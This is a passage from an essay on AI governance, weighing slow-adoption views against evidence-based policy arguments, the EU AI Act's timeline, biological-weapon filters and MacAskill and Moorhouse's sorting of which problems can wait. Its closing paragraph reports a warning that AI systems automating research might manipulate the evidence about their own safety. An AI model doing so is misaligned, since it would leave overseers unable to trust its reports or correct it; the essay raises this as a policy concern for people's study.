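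The history of the EU's law supports them. Its drafters foresaw specific uses but missed the most important product of the decade, and the law was saved because it could still be changed. The modest effects on jobs so far also fit their view that AI will spread slowly. Anthropic's research threshold is harder to reconcile with that view, because a laboratory can use its own models without waiting for millions of businesses to reorganise. Slow adoption elsewhere would not delay acceleration inside the company. They could fairly reply that faster improvement on well-specified tasks, which is mostly what METR measured, falls far short of power over the outside world. But that reply is also a forecast, and a government that relied on it would be betting that there will be time to respond.

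In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policy should rest on evidence, but argue that governments systematically neglect some risks when they demand too much of it before acting. Harms that are new or hard to measure leave less evidence than familiar ones, and companies control much of the information about their own products. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades. The paper therefore recommends laws that produce evidence and lists 15 aims for them, including registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments and incident reports.

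METR's experience strongly supports this argument. The most informative evidence about the speed of AI research was inside one company, which decided who could see it and what they could publish. A government that insisted on public proof would have had to wait for Anthropic to announce that it had met its own threshold. But the EU's delayed rules show that lawmakers who act early can impose duties that nobody is ready to carry out or enforce. That problem affects laws that restrict products much more than laws that require companies to report what they know.

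Narayanan and Kapoor support many of the same measures, so the dispute is limited to restrictions on AI meant to prevent harms that nobody has yet demonstrated. Requiring proof of harm before adopting filters against biological weapons would mean waiting until somebody had used AI to make such a weapon, which would be very dangerous. The filters have comparatively minor drawbacks, and a company can loosen them in an afternoon. A ban on training larger models would have far greater drawbacks and might concentrate power in the way that Narayanan and Kapoor fear, so it would need much better evidence.

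In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which problems can wait. They think AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in about a decade and would also help people solve many of the resulting problems, so preparing for those problems today would waste effort. They recommend starting now on problems that will arrive before that help does, that take a long time to prepare for, or that people can solve only while nobody yet has an interest in blocking a solution. Among these they include extreme concentrations of power and the status of digital minds.

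This sorting works fairly well on the earlier cases. Rules for AI in recruitment could wait, because an unfair system harms people one at a time, and inspectors can find the harm and order the company to fix it. Rules for AI-accelerated research had to come early, because the technology could change too much while the law was being made. The EU took about three years and three months to bring its 2021 draft AI law into force. If AI progressed at double its usual rate, six and a half years of normal progress would happen in that time, and the final text would be more out of date than the 2021 draft was when ChatGPT appeared. Rules for digital minds also belong in the early group, because once companies own millions of systems that might be conscious, they will have a strong financial interest in whether those systems are considered conscious.

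But deciding what can wait also requires predicting whether trustworthy AI help will arrive in time, and it may not. Anthropic's policy warns that once research is automated, AI systems might produce much of the evidence about their own safety, and people would then have to consider whether the systems had manipulated it. A committee that left a hard question to a later AI would first have to determine whether to trust the answer.
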